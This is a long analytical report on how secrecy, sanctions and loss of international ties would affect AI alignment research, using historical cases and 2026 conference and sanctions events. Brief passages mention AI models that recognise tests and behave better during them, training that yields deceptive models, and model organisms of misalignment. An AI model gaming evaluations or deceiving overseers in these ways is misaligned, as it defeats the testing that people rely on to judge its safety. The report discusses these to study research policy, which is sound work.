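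Army officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and knew the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and that slow neutrons split far more atoms. In water, less than a tenth of the amount needed for a bomb, and perhaps as little as a hundredth, could start a chain reaction and release enough radiation to kill people nearby.

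Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found that workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of a wall, close enough for neutrons to pass between them. *Feynman's War* (Galison, 1998) uses wartime archives to reconstruct the advice Feynman gave at a meeting on 25 April 1944. For example, if half the uranium was uranium-235, the plant could safely keep only 350 grams in water unless it added cadmium to absorb neutrons.

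The Army wanted Feynman to give the engineers rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers were told the physics. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and gave permission. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations. Galison found that an Army officer made his own estimate for some new storage tanks that November and suggested coating them with cadmium. Feynman calculated that the tanks didn't need it, but people outside Los Alamos were now looking for the danger themselves.

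The exchange with the colonel rests on the memory of a man who enjoyed telling stories about himself, but the archives confirm the visit, the meeting and the storage limits.

Feynman also recalled a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them what they were working on. The soldiers had also got a new supervisor and begun to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose of the work accounts for only part of the ninefold improvement. But they invented some of the faster methods themselves, which they could hardly have done without knowing what the calculations were for.

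A classified AI project could easily repeat the Oak Ridge mistake. Its managers might give evaluators a list of forbidden behaviours to test for without telling them how the model was trained or what its users planned to do with it. The evaluators could then complete every test and still miss a danger that was obvious to colleagues who knew those things.

### The warning before Chernobyl

Engineers discovered a flaw in the emergency shutdown system of Soviet RBMK reactors three years before the Chernobyl disaster. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains the fault. Operators controlled the reactor with rods that absorb neutrons. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, there was water below the graphite. When the rod dropped, the graphite pushed out that water, which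 had been absorbing some neutrons. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly increase the power at the bottom of the reactor.

Engineers noticed the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief engineering organisation told all RBMK plants that it planned to restrict the complete withdrawal of control rods, but it never did, and the matter was apparently forgotten. On 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl had withdrawn nearly all the rods when they started an emergency shutdown. The IAEA advisers consider the effect the most likely final cause of the explosion, though they say nobody may ever know for certain.

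Anatoly Dyatlov, the manager who supervised the test that night, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation never mentioned that the shutdown system could have the opposite effect. He had been convicted over the accident, so he had a strong reason to blame the designers. His account is compatible with the 1983 notice, which warned the plants that a restriction was coming but did not make the danger clear. The IAEA report accordingly blames poor communication, a weak regulator and the lack of independent safety reviews, rather than secrecy as such.

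The Soviet authorities concealed more after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, their experts emphasised the operators' violations and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the explanation plausible and did not formally revise their conclusions until 1992.

AI companies can learn more from the years before the accident than from the concealment afterwards. A company could warn every competitor that a certain training method sometimes produces deceptive models, and the warning could have no effect if nobody had the job of checking what each competitor did about it.

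### What secrecy orders did to inventors

Oak Ridge and Chernobyl are single cases, but US patent records make it possible to measure the effects of secrecy across many inventions. During the Second World War, the patent office ordered about 11,200 applications to be kept secret, covering inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors who disclosed them risked prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied what happened to later inventions.

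Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. Gross instead compared secret patents with open ones from the same year and technical class, and checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an inventor who had applied in 1940 might have kept quiet for five years, and one who had applied in 1945 for only a few months.

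Secret patents filed in 1945 were not more likely overall to receive later citations than those filed in 1940, but among owners without wartime research contracts, they were nearly 15% more likely to. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself caused the difference. The loss was mostly in inventions that other people would have made three or four years later, and it faded after that. Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their research to other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960.

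Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may be why their work did not suffer. In AI, cleared staff inside a government project would be like the contractors, while universities and nonprofits would be like the other owners, who lost most. A gap of three or four years in follow-on work may be tolerable in chemistry, but in AI it would cover several generations of frontier models.

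Gross also found that the orders worked. Technical terms from the secret patents did not become more common in books or other patents until 1945. This is evidence about what the public could read, but not much evidence about what foreign spies could learn.

American cryptographers later negotiated a milder arrangement. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes but not forbid publication. Davida, a member of the group, objected even to that, but the field continued to publish openly. Alignment researchers would have less bargaining power, because many of them need access to the models a government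 would want to protect, whereas cryptographers could do most of their work without anything from the NSA.

### How AI differs from uranium

Scientists at Los Alamos could identify the danger at the Oak Ridge plant within days because they already understood the physics, though redesigning the plant took months. Neutrons behave the same way everywhere, and Feynman could explain the essentials in one meeting. Nobody has a comparable theory of how training shapes a model's goals. Secrecy at an AI project would hide some known dangers, but it would also keep out people who might discover unknown ones, and that loss is much harder to notice or measure.

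Another difference from uranium is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. A small team could therefore get reassuring results again and again from a model that is not safe. More testers using different methods would be more likely to notice the problem.

Another difference strengthens the case for secrecy. A foreign power that stole every blueprint of Oak Ridge would still have had to build an enormous plant, but a stolen AI model can run on any suitable computers within days.

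### A few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest argument against secret development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He used to think openness would make the race between developers worse, but now believes they are racing about as hard as they can anyway.

Kokotajlo guessed that 3 to 9 months usually pass between the creation of a new frontier capability and its announcement. He expects the delay to grow as companies approach AGI, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition or a government-ordered shutdown. He also expects automation to let them manage with fewer staff. He predicts that eventually only a few dozen people will be responsible for finding out whether the most advanced models are aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials will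 read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. This group will hesitate to consult outside experts, since any of them might leak information. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that the group believes to be aligned.

His main remedy is to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company uses internally. Companies would also publish their models' scores on important tests and a safety case that employees could criticise in public. He estimates that these measures would apply 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

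The "few dozen" predicted for a closed project is well below today's numbers. OpenAI alone had about 200 safety staff by one estimate in March 2026. But a company can employ 200 people and show its newest model to only 30 of them, and requiring security clearances would reduce the number further. METR's experience shows how small the groups with full information can be even now.

The delay matters more now than when Kokotajlo wrote. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5, so even the shortest delay in his range could leave outsiders a version behind.

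The figure of 10,000 is harder to defend, because it is several times the size of the field. If 50 insiders were judging a model, adding 750 outside specialists would multiply their number by 16. Adding 10,000 people would multiply it by 200, but most of them would have to come from neighbouring subjects such as computer security and statistics. They could still look for failures, as Amazon's researchers did when they found the jailbreak in Fable 5. The access Kokotajlo proposes lets people question a model but not examine its parameters, so it would help evaluation much more than interpretability.

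With automated oversight, a few dozen people might supervise thousands of AI systems doing research. That weakens Kokotajlo's argument if the systems are trustworthy. If they are not, those few dozen people would be checking a very large amount of unreliable work.

Kokotajlo responds to the security objection by arguing that the Chinese government would probably find out anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from most of Congress but not from Stalin, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed secrets to the Soviet Union. This comparison supports Kokotajlo's claim as it applies to a secret project's existence and progress. It gives less support for publishing technical details, since the fact that spies obtained some secrets is a poor reason to publish the rest.

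### When secrecy helps

Secrecy protects a lead, and a cautious developer can use that lead to test its models properly. The most valuable training methods are often ideas that an employee could explain in an hour, so they are easy to copy. According to a US indictment, a Google employee took AI code out of the company by pasting it into a notes application and saving the notes as PDF files.

Withholding a scientific result may have helped the Allies in the Second World War. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and he reluctantly agreed not to publish. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbs too many, and he had no published result to check his own against. The German project pursued heavy water instead. Germany also lacked the materials and workers for a full bomb programme, so Fermi's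 silence was probably not decisive.

But secrecy can also keep a government from discovering that it isn't in a close race. In the late 1950s, classified US forecasts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1961. In 1961, a secret estimate put the number at four, compared with about 40 American ones. Analysts had spent years planning for a Soviet advantage that did not exist, using forecasts that few outsiders could examine. An AI project with equally bad information about China might cut its safety testing because it wrongly believed China was close to catching up.

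### Publishing only the alignment methods

One compromise is to keep capability research secret and publish everything that makes models safer. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that governments release the code, training procedures and tests for their alignment methods. It argues that if a country published a better way to detect deception, it would keep its lead and its rivals would become less likely to lose control of their own AI. An independent authority would decide what counts as alignment, and international inspectors would check compliance, much as they do for nuclear material.

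Some alignment methods also make models more capable. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and makes a model better behaved and more useful. The essay suggests removing the details that help capability research, and accepting a small loss when they can't be removed. According to the essay, interpretability tools, monitoring systems, tests and the results of simulated attacks are mostly safe to publish.

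That list understates the risk of publishing attacks, since criminals could use a published jailbreak too. Published tests can also end up in the training data of later models, which may learn to recognise them.

The essay also assumes that alignment offers no military advantage, but a government might well classify a method that made its models more dependable than an enemy's.

Even if governments agreed to publish, outsiders might not be able to check the results. Suppose a classified project released a lie detector that worked on its newest model. A university could read the code and try it on an open-weight model, but if it failed there, nobody outside the project could tell whether the method was weak or the secret model was different. Publication would still be useful because other developers could test the method on their own models. It would help most with the second test of survival,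 which is whether results reach the people who build the strongest models.

### Four levels of openness

Kokotajlo's group went further in 2026 with Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. A supplement to the plan compares four arrangements, all of which protect model parameters, let each government check that the other is keeping the agreement, and give the public access to finished models.

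| Arrangement | What the public learns about new research | Who can experiment on unreleased models | Estimated share of new algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything, immediately | Anyone who buys computing time | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports with sensitive parts removed | Researchers inside a secure site | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Researchers who live on the site and cannot communicate with outsiders | About 14% |
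| Shutdown | There is no large-scale research to report | Nobody, since there are no new models | None, since there are no new algorithms |

The plan recommends total research transparency, but the model parameters would stay in the data centre. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make them hard to steal. A one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days to copy even if a thief used the whole connection, and everything sent out would also appear in a public database.

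The main advantage is that far more people could check the safety of new models. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because competitors would see them at once. The supplement admits that companies might avoid research that could make them look bad, since they could not hide the results. Planned Obsolescence supports the idea but points out that governments would have to force very powerful companies to give up most of their intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

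The leak estimates allow a rough calculation of that loss. Suppose a country is 12 months ahead, and half of the lead comes from better algorithms. If rivals could use leaked algorithms at once, the lead would shrink by about 4 months under total transparency, nearly 3 under filtered transparency, and less than 1 under algorithmic security. On these numbers, hiding the research from the public but letting researchers come and go would preserve only a little over a month more of the lead than publishing nearly everything. The plan's writers call their estimates very rough and say they are not security experts, so a government would be unlikely to accept the figures without its own study.

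A war over Taiwan would rule out most of this plan, because the plan depends on American and Chinese inspectors working in each other's data centres. A government could still choose a national version of filtered transparency, with cleared auditors from several organisations and regular public reports. In this example, that would give up about 2 more months of the lead than locking researchers in. But alignment researchers could move between the project and outside groups, taking at least a general understanding of the newest models with them.

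## What do sanctions and broken scientific ties do to research?

Sanctions can separate researchers even when their results are public, by making it illegal to pay, host or publish certain people and institutions. Political hostility can separate them without any new law. Economists and political scientists have measured how past breaks like these affected research.

### The collapse of 1914

When the First World War began, scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with their colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the break by boycotting scientists from the defeated countries. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the damage using two worldwide censuses of university scientists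 and the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

The share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to domestic work. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than omitting it for political reasons.

To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the best foreign research with fields that had relied on research at home. American biochemists, unlike American biologists, had depended heavily on work from the enemy camp. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The economists also checked whether the war had caused this by disrupting some fields more than others. The pattern held when they allowed for wartime changes in each field on each side, and when they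 left out chemists, who did most of the weapons work. Obituaries also showed that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in greater numbers.

Scientists of above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. Those who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research suffered at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3%. Alignment research is a small field in which many people build on the work of a few groups, so losing contact with two or three of those groups could matter more than their size suggests.

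The 30% figure probably overstates what sanctions alone would do today, because a postal blockade can't stop a researcher in Beijing from reading a London team's paper the day it goes online. But Iaria and colleagues note that the main difficulty now is finding the important work among millions of papers. Researchers do much of that at conferences and by talking to colleagues, and sanctions can still interrupt both.

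### Suspicion without a ban

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, studies the publications of more than 113,000 scientists between 2015 and 2021. It compares Americans who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. The first group became less productive, especially when frequently cited papers counted for more.

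*What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, adds that in the most affected fields both countries published less in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world. The pandemic may partly explain the 2020 result. In interviews, scientists said they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese partners, and had lost talented staff and access to laboratories as a result.

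The government had not banned these collaborations. AI researchers describe similar caution today. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University, two of China's best. These are personal impressions, but the same article describes a study of 1.4 million publications, which found that joint US-Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019.

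### How a sanctions list reaches a conference

The US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) keeps a list of "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), whom Americans may not do business with. The list includes some research institutes, though it has traditionally been associated with drug traffickers and militants.

This affects AI research because the main machine-learning conferences are American organisations, even when they meet abroad. NeurIPS, the best known, is run by a foundation in California. Its *Institutional Eligibility* rules treat peer review, editing and publishing as services that US law forbids it to provide to an SDN, so NeurIPS rejects papers from SDNs and from anyone it reasonably believes to be affiliated with one.

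On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's conference that linked to the wrong database. The link led to OFAC's general search tool, which also covers organisations under milder restrictions, so the handbook seemed to exclude all of them. That would have shut out Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026), some researchers outside China also began a boycott. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore refused to review papers, despite having no connection with any listed institution.

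On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large state-backed federation, responded in its *Statement* (2026) by ending its funding for travel to NeurIPS 2026. It also said it would no longer count papers accepted there as major achievements in applications for its own grants. Later that day NeurIPS apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and limited the ban to SDNs again, as Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters.

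The apology did not end the boycott. The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its position and that many Chinese scientists had decided not to submit papers, fearing that a NeurIPS publication would look politically incorrect and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive. A real ban would give these bodies a much stronger reason to build an alternative to NeurIPS than the clerical error did, which lasted four days.

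The narrower rule has affected Russian researchers. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* (2026), relying on a social media post, describes a computer-aided design paper that reviewers at ICLR, another leading conference, had rated highly. The organisers accepted it for a talk in January 2026 but rejected it in April, after noticing that the authors had done the work at a Russian institute on the SDN list. ICLR did not exclude Russians in general, however. Yandex Research's *Papers accepted to ICLR 2026* lists six papers by its team and collaborators, and HSE University's *HSE FCS Researchers Showcase AI and Bioinformatics Breakthroughs at ICLR 2026* (2026) reports that researchers from a Moscow university took part.

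Sanctions of this kind depend on where somebody works, while the June 2026 order against Anthropic depended on nationality. If Washington put a Chinese university on the SDN list, a Chinese citizen at Oxford could still publish at NeurIPS, but an American might not be able to publish a paper there that was co-written with someone at the listed university.

Journals and conferences may have some room to negotiate over US sanctions rules. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least disclose whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

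### Payments, visas and accounts

Country-wide sanctions restrict much more than a list of institutions does. The United States tightened its sanctions on Iran on 24 August 2026, several months after the ceasefire in that year's war. In *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026), the University of California told staff that OFAC had suspended five general licences, which had allowed many academic activities without individual permission. Researchers had until 8 September to stop those activities or get their own licence, but an application takes 3 to 12 months or longer.

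The university told staff to check with an export control officer before continuing any research exchange, conference, payment or transfer of data or software involving Iran. Even teaching a class at an Iranian university by video needed a review. A joint project on AI could have lost its shared code, funding and weekly calls within 15 days.

Working with foreign scholars generally requires no licence unless the research is restricted or a sanctioned country or organisation is involved, according to the University of California's *International Collaborations and Economic and Trade Sanctions (OFAC)*. China, the world's largest producer of AI papers, is not under country-wide sanctions. But if a war over Taiwan led Washington to treat China as it treats Iran, the same rules would apply to China.

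Cloud providers also could not rent computers to sanctioned customers, and American code-hosting sites would have to restrict those customers' accounts. In 2019 GitHub, where most AI researchers store and share their code, restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea. It restored full service in Iran in 2021 after getting a US licence. Visas can be a barrier even without sanctions. Roudi has never attended NeurIPS, partly because Iranians have to spend so long applying for an American visa.

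### Chinese models as a dependency

Many alignment researchers outside China depend on Chinese models every day. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese-made models "unavoidable" in global AI.

A WIRED analysis of more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers, published in January 2026, found that more than 60 papers by US authors used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). The analysis covers AI research in general, and there seems to be no similar count for alignment research. The share of papers using Qwen is probably higher in alignment, because so much of that work needs access to a model's parameters. Betley and colleagues, for example, used a Qwen model as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o in their 2025 study of how narrow training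 can cause general misbehaviour.

The dependency is mutual. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, a Ben's Bites repost of WIRED's figures, reports that 106 Chinese papers used Llama, the open-weight model family from the American company Meta.

The US government may act against the companies that make these models. In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The advisory itself has no legal force, but it could lead to stronger action.

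The mildest result would be stricter limits at American AI companies, which might block customers who send huge numbers of unusual questions. An alignment researcher testing a model for deception can look much like a distiller, so these limits could also affect safety work. Washington could instead stop American companies from selling chips or software to the six firms. Researchers could still download the firms' models, but the firms would find it harder to make new ones. The harshest likely step would be putting the firms on the SDN list. NeurIPS would then have to reject every paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, and American universities would need legal advice before using its models. US sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, but it is unclear whether a model's parameters would count.

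A successful crackdown on distillation could also make open-weight models less useful, even if none were banned. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, stopping distillation would leave alignment researchers with open models that lag further behind the frontier.

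### New releases and old files

A group that loses access to new models can still use the ones it has already downloaded. They run on the group's own computers without the developer's help, and nobody can switch them off from abroad.

| Measure | New Chinese models | Files already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing stops companies from releasing parameters | Unavailable | Still usable |
| An American hosting site removes Chinese models | Available elsewhere, with more effort | Still usable |
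| Washington puts a developer on the SDN list | Legally risky for Americans | Probably usable, though cautious universities may forbid it |
| Washington bans the use of Chinese models | Illegal for anyone the ban covers | Illegal for the same people |

*Likely effects on alignment researchers. None of these measures was in force across the board in early December 2026.*

Only the last measure would force American researchers to stop working with the model files they already have. The others would leave them with models that slowly go out of date. If Chinese releases stopped and nobody replaced them, their present lag of 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models would grow to 21 to 30 months after a year and a half. If a chip shortage also halved the pace of frontier development over that period, the gap would equal only 12 to 21 months of progress at the normal pace. An American company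 could narrow the gap by releasing a strong open-weight model.

### What rivals can safely share

Rivals have sometimes helped each other with safety. In the early 1960s American officials shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They could do this because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar opportunities in AI.

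They assessed four areas of research for four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems, such as how much compute a country used | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, since inspectors may learn about chips and security | Backdoors, which open development makes easier to find | Easier |
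| Protocols: shared standards and best practices | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Low, though states may push standards that favour them | Easier |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Possible, since most tools have many uses | Limited, because both sides can see how the tools are used | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse and tampering | Harder |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Unlikely directly | Possible, since some methods bring out a model's full abilities | Likely for cyber or weapons tests | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests | Harder |

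Bucknall and colleagues based these verdicts on argument and precedent, because nobody has measured how much such projects leak. They found exceptions within each area. Tests for false or biased content reveal much less than tests for hacking, and software for running tests is safer to share than the most sensitive tests. They do not recommend avoiding cooperation in the two harder areas.

The two easier areas include little alignment research. Protocols mostly record what people already know, and verification mainly checks whether governments and companies are telling the truth. The same four risks apply to other work. If American and Chinese teams study the internals of the same open-weight model, both already have the parameters, so there is little to steal and little opportunity for sabotage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would be riskier to share, because it also makes models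 more useful. Interpretability on open models looks like one of the safest kinds of alignment research to share, although a discovery could still help somebody build a better model.

### The official channels

Governments have tried to coordinate AI testing through a network of public institutes. Its ten founding members in November 2024 included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. Members ran a joint pilot test using software from the British institute and Singapore. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name. The network can compare testing methods, but it gives no member a right to test another country's models, and in 2026 Washington's order cut off the British institute along with everyone else.

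The network is therefore a way for allies to share methods, and the main rivals have to talk elsewhere. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss AI. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Discussions in 2026 have focused more on competition. Reuters reports that at talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

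Unofficial meetings have achieved more on alignment itself. The Singapore consensus of May 2026, for example, had contributors from Huawei and other Chinese companies as well as the leading American ones. Such meetings need visas and invitations, so a war would stop them early. If the United States put Huawei on the SDN list, American participants would also need legal advice before organising one with the company.

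### Would alignment research lose much?

Direct collaboration between the United States and China is a small part of AI research. WIRED found it in 141 of 5,290 NeurIPS papers (2.7%), compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) a year earlier. If every joint paper had disappeared and the researchers had written nothing in their place, NeurIPS would have lost less than 3% of its papers.

Alignment research may lose even less. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The companies with the strongest models and the largest safety teams are American. They would keep their staff after a complete break with China, except for the few who lost their visas.

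But counting joint papers misses most of the ways researchers depend on one another. American biochemists suffered in 1914 because they could no longer read German papers, though most had probably never written one with a German. Chinese researchers presented more papers at NeurIPS in 2025 than Americans did, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. If many of them moved to domestic conferences and published in Chinese, researchers elsewhere would find fewer of their results, even if the papers were free to read. The few joint papers may also be unusually good. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* analysed more than five million papers and found that joint work had more impact, though stronger researchers may be more likely to have foreign partners.

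The loss looks even larger by the second test of survival, which is whether results reach the people who build the strongest models. Some of those people work in China, a few months behind the American leaders, and they could cause a disaster as easily as anyone else. After a break in scientific ties, they could still read what American and British researchers published. But if a method failed on their own model, they could not ask those researchers why, and nobody outside China would hear about the failure.

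Losing Chinese co-authors would probably do little damage to an American or British research group, and losing new Chinese models would do more. The harm to the world is harder to estimate because it depends on how much Chinese developers currently learn from foreign alignment research and whether they could do that work alone. Tsinghua and other Chinese groups already study alignment, so China would not start from nothing. But each country would have to discover many dangers for itself, with fewer people checking its work.

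## Which alignment work can run on open models and few chips?

A research group cut off from new models could still use the ones it had already downloaded. Interpretability of open-weight models, experiments with model organisms and most mathematical theory need few chips, and much of this work would therefore continue through a disruption. It is less certain that the results would still apply to frontier models.

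### What one server can do

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026), a study done at Amazon, uses open models from five developers to test mathematical predictions about alignment training. It reports using about 153 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. A single server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, a type released in 2020, could finish all the reported runs in about 19 hours. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the server for that long would cost about $300.

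Published totals may leave out failed experiments. But a project that needed 25 times its published compute would still occupy the server for only about a month, assuming the chips were busy 70% of the time.

Some interpretability work needs even less hardware. Franco, Rohr and colleagues did part of the work for *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) on a Mac with an M4 chip and 128 gigabytes of memory. Tracing how a small model handled one prompt took 5 to 10 seconds on ordinary processors. Doing the same for a larger model took about a minute on one A100.

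Model organisms also take little compute to train. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), training a flawed model took 20 to 75 minutes on one recent chip. A fairly large project might train three open models separately on each of 12 kinds of bad data and 12 matching kinds of good data, running each combination five times. At that rate, the 360 runs would take 120 to 450 GPU-hours.

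Building public toolkits takes far more compute. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that translate a model's internal activity into a list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and researchers hope that each feature matches a recognisable idea. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that training the first version took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. If GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, the usual estimate, and an A100 GPU runs at 40% of its theoretical speed, 20% is about 140,000 GPU-hours.

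| Work | GPU-hours | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing 3,000 prompts through a 2-billion-parameter model (Franco and colleagues) | About 50 | 6 hours |
| Testing a theory of alignment training (Xu and colleagues) | About 153 | 19 hours |
| Training 360 model organisms (illustration) | 120 to 450 | 15 to 56 hours |
| Describing about 51,000 internal signals (Franco and colleagues) | At least 480 | At least 2.5 days |
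| Training the first Gemma Scope | Roughly 140,000 | 2 years |

*The projects used different chips, so the times are only approximate.*

To make the second version, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first, and trained over 1 trillion parameters in total (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). This version covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Tools that follow information across layers need especially large amounts of compute (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). With the simplest method, doubling the number of layers quadruples the compute, though the team found a way to make it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

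### Looking inside open models

Franco and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce a particular answer. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and components called attention heads select which earlier tokens matter for the current one. The method starts with one such selection and splits the information reaching the head into contributions from earlier components. It then removes the most important contributions one at a time until the head stops selecting that token. Repeating this for each earlier component gives a map of the causes, called a circuit.

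For example, they prompted Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit showed the model identifying Dallas as a city and linking it to the word "state" before producing the correct answer, Austin. They needed no help from Google, because the model's parameters are public.

Nick Cammarata's work suggests that outsiders might be able to study much larger models this way. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that does not build frontier models. The work is about neurons, the basic units of a network, each of which outputs a single number. Many researchers had concluded that neurons mix unrelated concepts, partly because one famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They built sparse autoencoders largely to separate such mixtures.

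In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this conclusion was mostly wrong. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 7% more had two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. If the new estimate is right, researchers with few chips could study neurons directly instead of first training autoencoders, which takes a lot of computing power.

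Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other researchers are more sceptical. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. His figure does not contradict Cammarata's, since researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little about how they work together.

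In a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took more careful measurements on another Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. When they switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the part of the model they were testing, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

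Small groups can also check tools that they could not have built themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests several public collections of sparse autoencoders, using at most 150,000 samples of internal activity for each. One collection, Qwen Scope, filters out extreme values, but its release does not specify the cut-off, so the researchers tried three. Sanctions would make such guesswork more common, because researchers could no longer simply ask a foreign developer for the missing details.

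### Models with deliberate flaws

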